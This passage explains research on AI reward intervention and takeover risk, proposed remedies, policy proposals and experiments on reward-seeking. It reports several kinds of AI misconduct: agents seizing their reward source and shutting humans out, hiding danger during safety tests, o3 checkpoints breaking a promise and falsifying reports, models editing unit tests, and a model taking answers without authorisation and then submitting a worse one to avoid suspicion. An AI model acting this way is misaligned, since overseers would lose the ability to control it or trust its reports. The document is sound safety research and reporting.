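Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches that might avoid the problem: myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. They have concerns about all five, and Cohen explained many of these concerns in the interview.

A myopic agent has less to gain from an experiment, because the experiment takes up a larger share of the time it cares about. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent interested only in the next hour's reward would try to take over the world. He is nervous about extending the period, and warns that its nominal length can mislead. If the agent could break the clock in an hour and a half, so that the signal ending the episode never came, designers would have to consider how long that takes rather than how long it takes to conquer the world. BoMAI combines myopia with a sealed room, but people outside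 benefit only from what the operator has understood.

Cohen would most like developers to choose imitation learning. He argues that an accurate imitator of people would not take over the world, because no person has ever done so. He worries that developers will not be content with imitation because they will want systems that do better than people.

Quantilization, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, is a compromise between imitation and maximisation. A quantilizer imitates a person but selects only from, say, the best 10% of what that person would do, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the imitation. Stronger versions, which select from a smaller fraction, are more useful but rely more heavily on the imitation being accurate. For example, an imitator in an unfamiliar situation might give a strange action a probability of one in a million only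 because it can't rule the action out. A quantilizer that selects the best one in a trillion can multiply that probability by up to a trillion, so it could take the strange action every time. Cohen said that at this point the system is "really just optimizing". He thinks an imitator that asks for more demonstrations when it is unsure, like the one he designed with Hutter and Nanda, might solve this.

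Cohen said the main difficulty with risk aversion was turning the theory of the pessimistic agent into a working system. His own attempt was stuck at the time of the interview. He was more hopeful about RAMBO, a method that Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes had developed independently. RAMBO trains a policy to maximise expected reward and a model of the environment to minimise it, while requiring the model to still fit past data fairly well. Cohen thought a scaled-up version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman, but the developers tested RAMBO on learning from a fixed set of recorded data, and that test does not show this.

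In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent gets no reward and instead watches what people do, infers their goal and pursues it. The distal model is that people chose their actions to bring about good results. The proximal model is that they chose them so that the machine would record human-like actions, which their actions also reliably cause. An agent that accepted the proximal model would seize the machine and keep feeding it such recordings. Cohen thinks the agent might be somewhat more likely to dismiss this proximal model from the start than the one about the camera.

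### The press and DeepMind

In September 2022 Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, reported on the paper under the headline "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity". The story spread widely, and Slashdot posted an extract under the same headline. The extract includes background on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces pictures or text and another grades them, but the paper's argument is about agents that plan in order to obtain reward.

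The headline's "will" left out both the assumptions and the uncertainty. Cohen's sentence on Twitter began "Under the conditions we have identified" and went on to call an existential catastrophe "not just possible, but likely". Tangermann, in *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will "Likely" Annihilate Humankind*, quoted the whole sentence in the body of the article but only the second half beneath the headline. The condition matters because the paper gives no overall probability of catastrophe, and a reader who thought the six assumptions were unlikely to all hold could accept the entire argument without expecting one.

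DeepMind objected to being named in the coverage. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, a spokesperson said that the company "was not involved in this work", that the paper listed the affiliation in error, and that Hutter had contributed only in his university position. The authors had asked the journal for a correction, but the paper still named DeepMind when Vice published its article. Cohen also asked Vice's Motherboard to correct the headline. Motherboard refused because its policy was to change headlines only for factual errors, and Hutter's website described him as a senior researcher at DeepMind. The headline was right about where Hutter worked, but it could easily suggest that the company had backed the research. DeepMind would not say whether it agreed with the paper's conclusions.

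### Proposals for policy

In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter suggested a possible ban on agents that use a great deal of computing power to make long-term plans in environments with people. These conditions follow from their argument, since a short planning horizon or an environment without people would remove much of the danger. They did not say how far ahead an agent would have to plan, or how much computing power it would have to use, for the ban to apply. They also argued that armies have no use for such agents, because a weapon has to be "directable" as well as destructive, and that few enough groups were trying to build them that persuasion might work.

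Osborne and Cohen raised their concerns in Parliament on 25 January 2023, as the first witnesses in a House of Commons Science and Technology Committee session on the governance of AI (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* reported Osborne's warning that large technology firms were willing to abandon safeguards to keep up with competitors. This concern is separate from reward intervention, but it bears on whether developers would hold back voluntarily. The inquiry ended in May 2024 with the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024).

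Cohen developed the idea of a ban in "Regulating advanced artificial agents", published in *Science* in April 2024 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield. They proposed that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their argument, which no longer relies on the magic box example, is that if people may at some point withhold reward from an agent that maximises it, the agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process of providing it.

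The authors preferred a ban to mandatory safety tests because they thought tests were unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. An agent that recognised a test could behave well until it was over. Regulators would therefore have to decide which systems to forbid based on how developers build them and what resources they use.

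## Experiments with trained models

Cohen's papers contain little experimental data. The earliest data concerns BoMAI's Space Requirements assumption, roughly that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory.

### Memory and the size of the environment

In an appendix to the BoMAI paper, Cohen and colleagues tested a looser claim, that a larger environment takes more memory to model. They used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of small control problems for RL agents, from 3 September 2019. For each of ten environments, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured an environment's size by the number of variables that describe its state, and memory by the number of units in the network's widest hidden layer.

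Environments with 2 to 4 variables had networks 8 to 24 units wide, and those with 6 to 11 variables had networks 64 to 128 units wide. The two largest environments were an ordinary and a harder version of the same walking task. Both had 24 variables, but the network was 400 units wide for the ordinary version and 1,600 for the harder one.

This evidence only weakly supports the assumption. Programmers chose the widths, and there is no evidence that a narrower network would have failed. Some of the agents used methods such as deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions without learning a world-model. Comparing a pendulum with a walking robot also reveals little about what happens when a model of a room has to include the world outside it. Cohen and colleagues write that they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". They suggest testing whether an environment takes more memory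 to model than a smaller one entirely within it, but they had found no data on this.

### When staying close to human behaviour fails

A later experiment is relevant to imitation, the remedy Cohen liked best in 2022. Developers of language models commonly start with a base model that predicts human text, then train it with RL while penalizing it for differing too much from the base model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) asked how well this penalty would protect against a very capable agent.

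The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / β(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, β(a) is the base model's probability for the same action, and the sum runs over all actions. The unit is the nat. An agent that always does something the base model would do one time in 22,026 pays 10 nats, because ln 22,026 is about 10. If the base model would never do it, the penalty is infinite.

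The base model is only an estimate of the trusted human, so an agent can stay close to the model without staying close to the human. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the base model is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the base model exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the person is infinite.

The paper's main theorem shows that this gap is serious for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which, like AIXI, considers every computable hypothesis and favours short programs. For any event E that has not happened yet, each model of the demonstrator has a twin that behaves identically until E and then switches to a policy with near-maximal reward. The twin's program needs extra instructions to detect E, calculate reward and search for the policy. If these take Δ bits, the twin has at least 2^−Δ times the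 prior weight of the original. The two make the same predictions until E, so no amount of data from before E changes that ratio. Once E happens, the agent can pursue near-maximal reward for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits (about 14 nats if Δ is 20).

The proof about the pessimistic agent also used a hypothesis that matches the truth until E, but that hypothesis predicted disaster, which made the agent cautious. In this case, the hypothesis predicts that a human would suddenly start maximising reward, and the agent can exploit the imitator's failure to rule this out.

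More training data would help very little, because as the record grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art, played the student. Another program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received the score as reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mixtral was also the base model. The researchers set a fixed limit, or KL budget, on how far the agent could diverge from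 it over the whole conversation, instead of using the usual adjustable penalty.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Empty replies used few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Most of its divergence from Mixtral came at the start, because once the transcript contained several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. Agents with a budget of 10 nats could not stay silent as reliably, but they used almost all of their budget trying.

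The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, an agent within 10 nats of the base model was more than 10 nats from the people whose text the base model had learned to predict. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time, and the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent 82.3% of the time.

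Under the 20-nat budget, the proportion of empty replies rose in longer conversations, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

The experiment supports the theory's claim about amplification, that RL can find a simple behaviour to which an imitator assigns low probability and make it the norm. It does not show that policies with near-maximal reward are simple because they maximise reward, which the theorem also requires. Silence happened to be simple for other reasons, as the researchers acknowledge. The agent also exploited a poor measure of a good conversation rather than intervening in its reward, whereas the 2022 argument begins with a box whose number is always right.

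Cohen and his coauthors propose measuring the agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator he designed with Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its top models assigns. If three top models give an action probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and any agent that might take the action receives an infinite penalty. As long as the true demonstrator is among the top models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator.

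The drawback is that the agent may keep needing human help. Nobody knew how to build a practical version of the remedy, so the paper doesn't test it. Several models trained in parallel might substitute for the top models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. They also expect the method to limit performance, and describe their goal as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman".

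### Approval for one step at a time

Myopia was another remedy from 2022, and Google DeepMind developed a version that does not need BoMAI's sealed room. Whereas ordinary RL reinforces an action partly for later rewards, *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", reinforces it only for the immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

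Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, while covering the camera earns nothing now but 1 per step for the next ten steps. Over the eleven steps, covering earns 10 and working earns 6.6, so ordinary RL reinforces covering. Under MONA, the ten later rewards do not count, so covering the camera earns only whatever approval the overseer gives it, and the overseer has little reason to give any.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up undeserved reward later. An agent could still mislead the overseer about a single action, but *MONA* treats this as an easier problem. The agent also gains nothing by learning an opaque strategy, since the overseer would not reward steps whose purpose is hidden. The method reduces performance when the best plan contains a step whose value the overseer cannot recognize, because ordinary RL might discover that plan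 by trial and error.

BoMAI plans freely across a whole episode, but the room prevents it from gaining anything outside. A MONA agent can act in the open world for many steps, and its safety depends on the overseer's judgement of each one. BoMAI's objective also determines how it plans, whereas MONA limits only the planning that comes from optimisation, so it would not remove long-term planning that a language model can pick up from human text before RL begins. Cohen's warning about extending the period also applies to MONA, which fails if an agent can take control of the source of approval within one step.

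### Do trained models follow the grader?

Turner argued that RL need not produce an agent that wants reward. Cohen's reply left open whether an agent would choose the task or the reward signal if the two conflicted, which rarely happens in training. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

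In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about graders and users. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one way of writing a list in the programming language Python and users prefer another. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. If each copy writes lists in the way it thinks the grader prefers, its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, which is how the researchers define reward-seeking.

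The experiments had to set two authorities against each other. In early trials that described only one authority's preferences, models inferred that the others would agree, so a model that wrote to please the grader might really have been trying to please users. The researchers did not just state these preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

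The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python problems but mixed on longer programming exercises.

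In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little, but learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

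Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks graded by unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). Both models had learned to get reward by editing the test files. On the list-writing choice, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

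These results are evidence against the strongest version of Turner's objection, which holds that reward shapes a model's habits but never becomes something the model acts on. They do not show that every model trained with RL comes to pursue reward. The o3 evidence comes from one run and mostly short tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study by Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checked answers. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to make their method reliable, and had warned that a null result on a new model might reflect a poor set-up. The result therefore does not establish that Olmo is indifferent to its grader,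 but it does mean that the o3 findings cannot simply be generalised to other models.

### Why variety might matter

The difference between models might depend on what RL selects for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with success. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader and earn 0.6 on average, while the rest earn 0.4. If each kind of answer then becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share that mention the grader rises from 50% to 60%, even if mentioning the grader didn't cause the higher scores. In the paper's toy simulation, a trait with no effect on reward rose when it was correlated with good actions and fell when the correlation was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not change. This fits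 Turner's later point that a model can get thoughts about reward from human text, which RL can then strengthen.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general way to measure such pressures. It predicts that more varied training, using the same total computing power, will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A habit that helps on only one of a hundred kinds of task gets about a hundredth of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

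This is consistent with Cohen's example of an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar games. It also suggests why Turner's rubbish-collecting robot, trained on one task, might never care about the button. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as just one of a family of motivations that would all do about equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

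### From pleasing a grader to taking control

The experiments match Cohen's theory most closely on ambiguity. His distal and proximal models predict the same rewards until something separates them. Similarly, an o3 model that kept promises looked honest until the documents separated the grader's wishes from the leadership's. The experiments match less well with Cohen's view that a very successful agent must be aiming at reward. The early o3 checkpoint, and perhaps Olmo, show that RL can clearly improve a model's scores without making it very sensitive to its grader. However, neither model was far enough beyond human ability to test his claim directly.

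Following a grader's preferences is also a much smaller step than the one in the 2022 argument. A model that writes lists the way the grader likes is still doing what the grader rewards. Cohen's agent would take over the process that produces the reward, so the grader's preferences would no longer affect it. The o3 checkpoints learned the grader's preferences from documents, whereas his agent would find out by experiment where its reward came from. The checkpoints' tasks were short and offered no lasting control, so the tests could not show whether the models would have sought it. Højmark and colleagues also cannot tell whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

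Editing a test file is closer to reward intervention, because the model changes the process that decides its score. But the model gains nothing once the task ends, and it doesn't need to keep anyone away from the file. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that comes nearer to the second half of Cohen's argument, in which the agent acts to stop people from interfering. The model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then gave up some of its score by submitting a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
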